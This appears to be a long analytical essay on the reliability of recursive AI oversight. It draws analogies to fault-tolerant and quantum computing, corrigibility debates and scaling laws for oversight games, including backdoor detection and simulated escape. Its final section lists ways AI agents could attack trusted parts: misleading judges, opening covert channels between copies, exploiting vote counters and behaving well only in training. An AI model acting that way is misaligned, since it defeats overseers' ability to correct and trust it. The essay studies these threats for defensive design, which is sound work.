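When asking questions changed the larger judge's verdict from correct to wrong, the judge had usually received a misleading answer. For example, one text included the fact that a group had paid a penalty, but not whether the group had disputed it. When the judge asked whether the group had paid "without dispute", the checking model answered no instead of answering that the text didn't address this. A better checking model might avoid such mistakes.

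The smaller judge more often asked the checking model about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and trusted that debater more once the model confirmed it. Such a statement is true whichever side is right, so confirming it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the verdict.

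## Chains of overseers

In debate, the judge may be far weaker than the debaters. Developers could instead have a system they already trust check or train a slightly more capable one, which would then oversee the next.

If a single failure ruins the chain, the links' success rates multiply, as in naive combination. If each link holds 95 per cent of the time, a chain of five links holds 77 per cent of the time and a chain of twenty holds 36 per cent of the time. Using fewer links doesn't necessarily help, because each overseer must then supervise a much stronger system and is more likely to fail.

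### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat each link as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat oversight. They use Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability

1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

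Equal ratings give each side a 50 per cent chance, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins 9 per cent of the time.

Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. Both depend on its general ability, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They assumed each rating stays flat until a model is capable enough to play the game, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and flattens again once further ability no longer helps.

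In the simplest case, both ratings rise by one point for every point of general ability. Let D be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and let a be the overseer's rating advantage over a system of equal general ability. If the chain covers the gap in n equal steps, it holds with probability

(1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))^(−n).

The table applies this formula to a gap of 400 points.

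| Steps | No advantage (a = 0) | a = 400 | a = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 30.6% | 88.2% |

More steps help only if the overseer has an advantage at equal ability. From the formula, two steps are better than one exactly when

10^(D/800) · (1 − 10^(−a/400)) > 2.

For a gap of 400 points, two steps are better than one only if the overseer's advantage, a, is above about 174, meaning that it beats an equally capable opponent more than about 73 per cent of the time. If the gap is below about 241 points, one step is better than two however large the advantage is.

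With a very large advantage, the best number of steps approaches D·ln(10)/400, where D is the gap in points, or about one step for every 174 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 steps, and Engels and colleagues found numerically that nine were best. In some cases, using the best number of steps raised the chance of success from about 5 to about 95 per cent.

However, no number of steps makes the chain as reliable as we like, because an overseer sometimes fails even against an equal. Over a gap of 4,000 points with a = 800, the chain fails least often with 23 steps, and it still fails 46 per cent of the time.

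The result changes if overseers gain more from general ability than their opponents do. Their advantage then grows along the chain, and with equal steps the odds of failure fall by a constant factor at each link. If these odds are 1 to 10 at the first link and halve at every later one, even a very long chain holds about 82 per cent of the time. If the odds stayed at 1 to 10, a chain of fifty links would hold less than 1 per cent of the time. Even in the favourable case, later links can't make up for the risk at the first few.

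### Four games and a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues estimated ratings for up to 14 models in four games. The overseers had to identify a hidden opponent in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, find a backdoor in a program, or stop a simulated AI from escaping. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that the whole chain succeeds with the best number of steps when the final system is rated 400 points above the first overseer.

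| Game | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Opponent's rating as ability rises | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly constant | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Almost constant | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | Rises | Mostly constant | 9.4% |

In the three games where overseers gain more from ability, the best number of steps increases with the gap. In the backdoor game, two steps are best for a range of moderate gaps, but one step is best for larger ones. The result for debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guesses wins half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

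These estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, and the calculation assumes that no rating levels off. In the backdoor game, even the strongest opponents won barely more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger opponents produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect than weaker opponents' working ones. Their success should therefore level off when nearly all their backdoors work, so the 10 per cent estimate may be too pessimistic.

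Engels and colleagues also consider a case in which developers repeat the whole process at regular intervals and any failure means permanent loss of control. If each repetition has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of avoiding failure drops below one half after seven repetitions.

### Links that are not independent

The researchers tested single links and multiplied the results, which assumes the links are independent. They acknowledge that dependence between real links could make errors either compound or partly cancel.

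Dependence between links can make a chain more reliable if the same causes defeat several links. In the two-step chain where a is 400, each link holds 76 per cent of the time. The chain would hold 57.7 per cent of the time if the links failed independently, 76 per cent if they always failed together, and 52 per cent if they never failed together.

The success rates themselves may also change, which is a more serious problem. Multiplying them is valid if each one is the chance that a link holds given that all earlier links held. But Engels and colleagues measured ordinary models that had not trained one another. In a real chain, an overseer may have learned its predecessor's blind spots, and the system it checks may share them. If this reduced the success rate from 95 to 85 per cent at every link after the first, a chain of five links would hold 50 per cent of the time instead of 77.

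### A restoring step between generations

A restoring step would have to find and repair a flawed overseer before it trains its successor. Suppose that each link introduces a flaw 5 per cent of the time, and that a flawed overseer always produces a flawed successor. After twenty links, the latest overseer is flawed with probability 64 per cent. If a restoring step repairs flawed overseers with probability r, the error map becomes

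x → (1 − r)(x + 0.05(1 − x)).

Over many generations, the probability of a flaw settles at 4.8 per cent if r is 50 per cent, and at 31 per cent if r is 10 per cent.

This works only if r doesn't fall as the systems become more capable and the damage is reversible. If one flaw in ten causes irreversible harm before anyone can repair the flaw, the chance of such harm over twenty generations is 9.5 per cent, even if r is 100 per cent. Engels and colleagues treat every failure as final, so their model doesn't include restoration.

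The repair also requires a test that detects flaws the previous overseer missed, so repeating the old test is not enough. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, studies checkers that give random verdicts but accept any given answer either at least two thirds of the time or at most one third of the time. Lu proves that the majority verdict of N independent runs differs from the checker's usual verdict with probability at most e^(−N/18), so 83 runs are enough to bring that probability below 1 per cent.

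But the vote doesn't change which answers the checker usually accepts. If the checker accepts a flawed successor on 70 per cent of runs, a vote over many runs will almost certainly accept it. Lu therefore requires separate evidence that the answers the checker usually accepts are correct. The theorem also doesn't apply to repeated calls to an AI judge whose errors are correlated.

Lu illustrates a related distinction with a program that repairs small logical programs. Letting it edit more parts of the code raised the number of tasks it could solve from 81 to 2,187. When the checker also returned an example on which a proposed repair failed, the program could solve the same tasks but needed about 10 calls to the checker on average instead of 1,094. The experiment used no neural network, but it shows that a new generation can find accepted answers much faster without any change in what the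 checker accepts.

A higher score also doesn't prove that a successor will work better in use. Lu proposes making fresh comparisons for each choice of successor and including a separately justified allowance for differences between testing and deployment. The limit on the chance of a wrong choice must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds. If that limit is 0.1 per cent for each of ten choices, the chance of at least one wrong choice is then at most 1 per cent, even if the errors aren't independent.

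### Errors from distillation

When each generation trains the next, distillation can add new errors. In Christiano's reliability proposal, a round of one ideal vote and two capability steps changed the error from x to 300x². If distilling the result adds an error δ, the map becomes

x → 300x² + δ.

This has a stable fixed point only if δ is below 1/1,200, or about 0.083 per cent. With δ at 0.05 per cent, the error settles at 0.061 per cent if it starts below 0.27 per cent. With δ at 0.1 per cent, the error grows from round to round even if the first model is perfect. The training procedure therefore needs its own error limit, and better voting can't reduce the errors that distillation introduces afterwards.

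Distillation can also remove errors. Suppose an overseer gets a random 10 per cent of training questions wrong. A model that sees many similar questions may learn the usual answer and ignore the exceptions. But if the overseer always makes the same mistake on one type of question, the model learns the mistake.

In his Farlamp project (2019–2020), Richard Möhn set out to measure which effect is stronger. Christiano funded the project. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes its aim as finding out when amplification raises or lowers the failure rate, and whether it always needs an explicit reliability step. Möhn planned to start from the code that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei had used for their toy problems. He would make the overseer fail at times and measure the effect on the overall failure rate, using both the original supervised learning and a version adapted to reinforcement learning.

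In *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, he reports some small experiments with supervised learning. In one encouraging result, the trained model became more reliable than the overseer that trained it, a human stand-in working with copies of the model. The other results either confirmed his understanding of the code or were useless because of mistakes, which he was glad to find before running more expensive experiments.

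Möhn's result shows that a model can learn to be more reliable than its overseer, but it comes from a tiny model on easy tasks. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, consistent overseer mistakes, or questions with several good answers. No published experiment seems to have followed overseer errors through many rounds of amplification and distillation with capable models, so the shape of the error map for a real chain is unknown.

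### A basin of attraction

Christiano has suggested that the systems themselves could provide the restoring step. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control. He argues that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that systems close enough to it tend to move closer.

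Agents generally prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so a distorted copy of human preferences would normally persist or drift further. But a corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can predict that the overseer would want it to understand them better. Christiano compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

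Suppose each generation adds one unit of deviation, and the system then helps its overseers remove half of the total. The deviation left after each correction stays below one unit, however many generations follow. Without correction, the deviation reaches five units after five generations, which might be outside the basin.

The edge of the basin would act as a threshold on the size of a deviation rather than on the probability of an error. A sudden large change could still push a system out. If this happens in 1 per cent of generations, a chain of fifty generations avoids it 61 per cent of the time. Christiano says that the basin lets him treat failures as discrete events, and that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against failures of reliability. Reliability amplification would therefore still be needed for sudden failures, although the basin would deal with gradual drift.

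He also distinguishes this kind of corrigibility from cooperation that is only a means to an end. If an agent accepts correction because its long-term values seem to match its overseer's, even a slight difference in those values may make it an adversary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that an AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than humans, but behave very differently when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle of corrigibility. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, rather than being a principle it explicitly considers.

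Jeremy Gillen makes a related objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He expects developers to fix the faults they can see but run out of evidence before they fix the most important ones. He compares them to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake, although it has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Training against a visible fault may also teach a system to pass the test while leaving the cause in place. Gillen doesn't think the AI's help would solve this, because the AI would also be guessing how it will behave under new conditions.

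In a quantum code, the syndrome reveals errors without anyone having to predict them. Gillen argues that developers have no comparable test for flaws that appear only later. In the restoring map, r would then be high for visible flaws and close to zero for hidden ones, which would accumulate. He accepts that each repair improves the odds a little, but considers this approach almost certain to fail. His conclusion depends on his own estimate of how many hidden flaws could survive testing, and he acknowledges that such estimates are hard to make without bias.

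Max Harms defends a version of the basin in *0. CAST* (2024), but he proposes making corrigibility the system's only goal rather than expecting it to emerge automatically from training the system to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He has since written that the metaphor makes a difficulty easy to miss: a small improvement in corrigibility might require a large change to the system, and that change could push it out of the basin.

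Even a chain that stays in the basin may lead to a bad outcome if the overseer's own values are mistaken. Wei Dai raises this problem in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). For example, an overseer may avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, and a corrigible AI might help them keep avoiding them. Dai argues that corrigibility is safe only if there is also a broad basin around the overseer's true values. But if that basin exists, approaches that try to learn human values directly could also tolerate small errors, and corrigibility would lose much of its claimed advantage.

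One commenter guessed that such a basin exists if people are careful enough, but that it is very thin along some dimensions. A chain could then tolerate large errors of one kind but only tiny errors of another, so an average error rate would not show whether the chain was safe.

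## Parts that must be reliable for redundancy to work

A chain of overseers depends on some things that no overseer in it can correct, such as the goal its developers set at the start. Fault-tolerant computers have parts like this too. Redundancy protects the rest of the machine, but an error in one of these trusted parts reaches the result uncorrected.

The simplest example is the last gate. Von Neumann pointed out that if a circuit delivers its answer on a single wire, the answer can't be more reliable than the gate that drives that wire. With ε at 0.5 per cent, an otherwise perfect circuit still gives a wrong answer once in 200 runs.

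His bundles of wires avoid this limit as long as the answer stays spread over many wires. But anyone who needs a single yes or no still has to read the bundle, and if they use another such gate to do so, the answer is again wrong at least one time in 200.

Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, argues that it is reasonable to assume the output is decoded without errors, because decoding only interprets the result for an outside observer. One protected computation can pass its encoded output directly to the next. He also shows that his decoding procedure is simple, so the real computation can't be happening in the decoder.

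Some machines don't need a single component to read a whole bundle of wires. For example, each wire could drive one of thousands of small motors whose forces add up. But an oversight system usually has to produce one decision, such as whether to deploy a model.

### Blueprint, wiring and voter

Von Neumann's multiplexing starts with a circuit designed as if its gates were perfect. If that design computes the wrong function, the multiplexed machine reliably computes the same wrong function.

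Littlewood and Rushby (2011) give an example from aviation in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Airbus flight control systems use channels with different designs so that one design error doesn't defeat all of them. But in 2008, an accident involving an A330 near Learmonth, Australia, was caused by a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data, in software that had no differently designed backup.

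Von Neumann also had to assume that the wiring never fails, as Gács points out. The wiring includes the permutations that keep errors in a bundle independent. In a large circuit, some wires have to be long, and longer wires are more likely to fail.

Triple modular redundancy is the engineering version of von Neumann's triplication. If each of the three modules fails independently 1 per cent of the time, a perfect voter reduces the error to 0.03 per cent. The error is 0.13 per cent if the voter fails 0.1 per cent of the time, and 1.03 per cent, worse than a single module, if it fails 1 per cent of the time. Engineers can triplicate the voters between stages so that the next vote corrects a faulty voter's error, but no later vote can correct the last voter.

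A selector can also choose the wrong copy. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 2005 flight from Hong Kong to London in which two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The two computers that controlled the fuel pumps compared their condition, and the "healthiest" one sent the commands. Both had known faults, and the one they selected couldn't transmit to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

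### The decoder in a quantum computer

The textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) assumes that the classical computer that decodes errors never makes mistakes, because ordinary chips fail far less often than qubits. If that computer produced a harmful correction once in a million rounds, the logical error rate couldn't fall below about one in a million per round, however large the code was.

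A threshold still exists even if the classical parts are noisy. As Knill, Laflamme and Zurek note in *Resilient Quantum Computation*, Aharonov and Ben-Or's proof doesn't require accurate classical computation. The designer then has to protect the classical steps too, for example by including them in the concatenated circuit, as *Local Decoders for the 2D and 4D Toric Code* (2016) suggests.

Protecting the classical steps makes the computer larger. Gottesman showed in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Overhead* (2013) that the number of physical qubits per logical qubit can stay constant as the computation grows, but only if classical computation is free and reliable. Without that assumption, the best overhead he guarantees grows as a power of the logarithm of the computation's size.

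Gottesman also warns against taking the assumption literally. If classical computation took no time, a classical computer could simulate the whole quantum computation, and the quantum computer would be unnecessary.

Proofs that noise makes computation impossible can also depend on which parts are trusted. *A lower bound on the space overhead of fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2022) points out that some of these proofs treat classical and quantum parts as equally noisy. Their conclusions no longer hold if the computation can use a noiseless classical computer.

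### A supply of fresh qubits

Error correction moves disorder out of the data and into helper qubits. The computer then has to reset those qubits to 0 or replace them, because a used helper can't absorb more disorder.

Without fresh qubits, noise pushes n qubits towards a completely random state. Their distance from that state is n bits if every qubit starts at 0. Reversible gates can't increase this distance. Depolarising noise, which replaces each qubit with a random one with probability p at every step, multiplies it by at most 1 − p. After t steps, the distance is at most n(1 − p)^t bits.

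With a million qubits and p at 1 per cent, less than one bit remains after about 1,375 steps. With a million times as many qubits, this takes about 2,750 steps, only twice as long. Aharonov, Ben-Or, Impagliazzo and Nisan proved in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* that the depth of noisy reversible circuits can grow only with the logarithm of their size. The limit applies to both classical and quantum circuits if all their inputs are present at the start.

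Ben-Or, Gottesman and Hassidim found in *Quantum Refrigerator* (2013) that other kinds of noise allow much longer computations. Amplitude damping makes qubits lose energy and fall towards 0, so spare qubits become fresh again when left idle. This lets the computation run for a time exponential in the number of qubits. According to *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs* (2026), the limit is polynomial for dephasing, which disturbs only a qubit's phase.

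*Complexity of Local Quantum Circuits under Nonunital Noise* (2024) turns this idea into a procedure for resetting a qubit. The procedure first randomises a group of helper qubits and lets the noise pull them towards a known state. It then moves the remaining disorder out of one helper and into the others, and swaps the clean helper into the circuit.

The rate at which fresh qubits arrive also limits memory. *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs* proves that a device with k resets per step and no classical feedback can retain information about its input for a time at most exponential in k, however many other qubits it has.

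### Automata that repair themselves

Gács wanted to remove the trusted wiring. He used a cellular automaton, a row of identical simple machines called cells. At each step, every cell updates its state based on its own state and its two neighbours' states, so the automaton needs no long wires.

Simple voting doesn't work in such a row. Suppose every cell should hold 0, and at each step it takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. A single wrong cell corrects itself, but two adjacent wrong cells outvote their correct neighbours and stay wrong. If each cell errs with probability p per step, a wrong pair appears at any given place with probability about p² per step. With p at 0.1 per cent, the row loses its stored bit after about a million steps, however long it is. Gács notes that nobody had fully proved this.

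On a two-dimensional grid, a simple vote is enough to preserve a bit. Under Andrei Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority value among itself and its neighbours to the north and east. The grid then stores the bit for a time that grows exponentially with the grid's size, according to *Local decoder for the toric code via signal exchange* (2026).

In one dimension, Boris Tsirelson had already built a reliable memory by giving cells different tasks at different places and times. But he assumed that the plan assigning those tasks never failed. Gács stored the plan in the cells themselves, where errors can damage it:

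1. The cells form blocks, and each block simulates a single cell of the same automaton.
2. These simulated cells form larger blocks, which simulate cells in turn.
3. Each level repairs damage that is too large for the level below, including damage to the organisation of the blocks.

This design makes the cells very complicated. *A local automaton for the 2D toric code* (Balasubramanian, Davydova and Lake, 2024) cites a rough estimate of between 2²⁴ and 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states per cell.

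Gács still assumes that a faulty cell breaks its rule for one step and then follows it again, so his theorem does not cover permanent damage. The 1986 automaton also needs a correctly encoded starting state and a common clock.

### Quantum computers with noisy control

Balasubramanian and colleagues adapted Tsirelson's method to quantum memory. Their decoder consists of small local operations that measure errors, correct them and soon discard the results, so it needs no reliable classical computer. However, its designers must fix the whole hierarchy of operations in advance, and all parts must update simultaneously.

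Another approach avoids measurements during the computation, so it doesn't need a classical computer to choose corrections along the way. Veroni, Paler and Giudice (2024), in *Universal quantum computation via scalable measurement-free error correction*, simulated such a scheme and found a threshold of about 0.12 per cent. *Demonstration of measurement-free universal fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2025) reports a trapped-ion experiment that ran a search algorithm on three logical qubits, though with a code that only detects errors.

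Pattison, Haah and Preskill (2026), in *Fault-tolerant quantum processor with minimal external control*, designed a chip that can run any program using at most 20 external wires. They proved that it has an error threshold even if every gate, measurement and wire is noisy. The program arrives encoded in a classical error-correcting code, which the noisy chip decodes fault-tolerantly. The design also tolerates some defective qubits.

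Their proof still requires a perfect clock, a correct layout and a user who decodes the output. Each logical gate on a chip with n qubits also takes time roughly proportional to n. Adding noiseless classical wires that carry signals instantly across the chip enlarges the trusted part but makes the computer much faster, because the time per gate then grows only as a power of the logarithm of n.

### Agreement despite traitors

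If no central voter is trustworthy, the participants can exchange messages and count the votes themselves. Without a public count, tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 participants, the limit mentioned in the discussion of Christiano's vote. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved this around 1980, and the problem became known as Byzantine agreement.

Three participants are too few to tolerate one traitor. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, Ann and Ben, who then compare what they received. Ann's order is to attack, but Ben says his was to retreat. Either the commander sent different orders or Ben is lying, and Ann can't tell which. She has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Ben has to retreat for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

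Signatures that nobody can forge solve this problem. If Ben shows Ann an order to retreat signed by the commander, she knows that the commander is the traitor. The loyal participants can then agree on what each person said, however many traitors there are. To take a majority vote on the right answer, they still need more loyal participants than traitors, or at least 2f + 1 participants in total. A group of ten could therefore tolerate four traitors instead of three.

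The signature scheme and the network that delivers the messages on time become trusted parts. Signatures also can't show whether an answer is true, so if ten copies of a model share a mistake, they can all sign the same wrong answer.

### A simple channel beside a complex one

Littlewood and Rushby combine a complex system with one that is simple enough to be free of faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, while the backup is a much simpler hard-wired system.

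Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails when the reactor needs to shut down, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B contains any critical fault at all. Littlewood and Rushby pessimistically assume that a faulty B fails whenever A does. The system then fails only if A fails and B is faulty. Whether B is faulty is a fixed fact about its design, so it doesn't affect the chance that A fails on a particular occasion. For known values of p_A and p_B,

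P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

Two ordinary channels don't allow this multiplication, because both may fail on the same difficult cases.

In practice, engineers have to estimate both probabilities, and one misunderstood requirement could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes that defeat both channels. With P_A and P_B as the estimates in the absence of such causes, the bound becomes

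C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

They consider C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻² plausible, which gives a failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the total just above 10⁻⁵.

The second channel, B, must stay simple, and it can also cause false alarms because either channel can shut down the reactor on its own. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that if testing reveals a single critical fault in B, engineers must replace the whole channel, because they can no longer claim that it is perfect.

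### Trusted parts in recursive oversight

Recursive oversight has at least six parts that play similar roles. For each part, the table gives an assumption, a possible test and the effect of failure.

| Part | Counterpart in computing | Assumption | Possible test | Effect of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question as posed | Specification | It asks what the overseers need to know and contains no false premise | Let separate teams write the question from the same goal; include questions with known false premises | All copies correctly answer the wrong question |
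| Splitting into subquestions | Blueprint | Correct subanswers are enough to reach the correct answer | Supply correct subanswers to problems with known solutions | The answer is wrong even if every subanswer is right |
| Routing of messages | Wiring | Messages arrive unchanged, and copies have no other way to communicate | Send marked messages, inspect the logs and try to break the isolation | Errors spread, and votes are no longer independent |
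| Rule for combining answers | Voter | It counts correctly and recognises equivalent answers | Feed it sets of answers for which the right result is known | A wrong answer can win against a correct majority |
| Final judge | Last gate or decoder | The judge is right on the questions that actually reach it | Let opponents choose hard questions with known answers | The system discards correct work or accepts false claims |
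| Training step | Manufacture of new parts | The new model behaves like the system it copies, including on unfamiliar inputs | Compare the two on new and deliberately misleading inputs | Every copy in the next round has the same flaw |

It is important to test parts separately because good overall results can hide a weak one. In MAKER's Towers of Hanoi run, the researchers supplied the decomposition, so success didn't show that a model could find it. Conversely, if researchers supply correct subanswers, any remaining error must come from splitting the question or combining the subanswers.

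The failure probabilities of trusted parts can add up. If each of the six fails 0.5 per cent of the time, the final answer can be wrong up to 3 per cent of the time, even if voting removes every other error. To keep the total below 0.1 per cent, each part must fail less than about 0.017 per cent of the time. Confirming this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 18,000 tests of each part with no failures, and the test questions must resemble those in real use.

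Fresh qubits also have a rough counterpart in new copies of a model. A new copy starts without the earlier discussion in its context, so it doesn't carry over mistakes from it. But it has the same weights as the other copies, so starting again doesn't remove mistakes that come from training.

### Agents that attack the trusted parts

The analogy fails most seriously when an agent deliberately attacks a trusted part. Suppose a system has a thousand parts, six of which must be reliable. A random fault has a 0.6 per cent chance of hitting one of those six, while an agent that can choose its target could hit one every time. The adversary in the quantum threshold proofs can't freely choose where faults occur, and in the usual model it can't interfere with the classical decoder.

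AI agents may be able to influence every part in the table. They could suggest a misleading version of the question, or a way of splitting it that hides a flaw. They could open a communication channel between copies, as the agents that METR investigated did with their message board. They could exploit a bug in the vote-counting program, persuade the judge of something false, or behave well only during training.

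Littlewood and Rushby's formula shows how much protection a simple checker gives against an attacker who can always defeat the complex channel. Such an attacker raises P_A to 1. With the other values unchanged, the bound on failure rises from 0.002 per cent to about 1 per cent. This is roughly the chance that the simple checker has a flaw, because the formula assumes that a flawed checker fails whenever the complex channel does. If the checker is perfect, the attacker can't get past it however often they try. But the formula doesn't cover an attacker who can alter the checker.

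Few oversight tasks allow such a simple checker. A short program can verify a formal proof or stop an agent from writing to certain files, but no known program can reliably tell whether a research plan is safe. The trusted classical computer in quantum computing is far more reliable than the qubits, whereas the final judge in AI oversight may be a person who makes mistakes as often as the models do. If a judge could reliably answer the original question alone, the recursion would be unnecessary.

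Gács's method of self-repair also depends on cells following the correct rule again after a fault. A training error changes the rule a model follows, so every new copy of the model follows the changed rule. To repair the error, developers need an earlier model they still trust or evidence that doesn't come from the faulty model.

Developers can protect some trusted parts with ordinary security measures, such as leaving routing and vote counting to conventional software that the agents have no permission to change. The final judge is harder to isolate because it has to read what the agents write.
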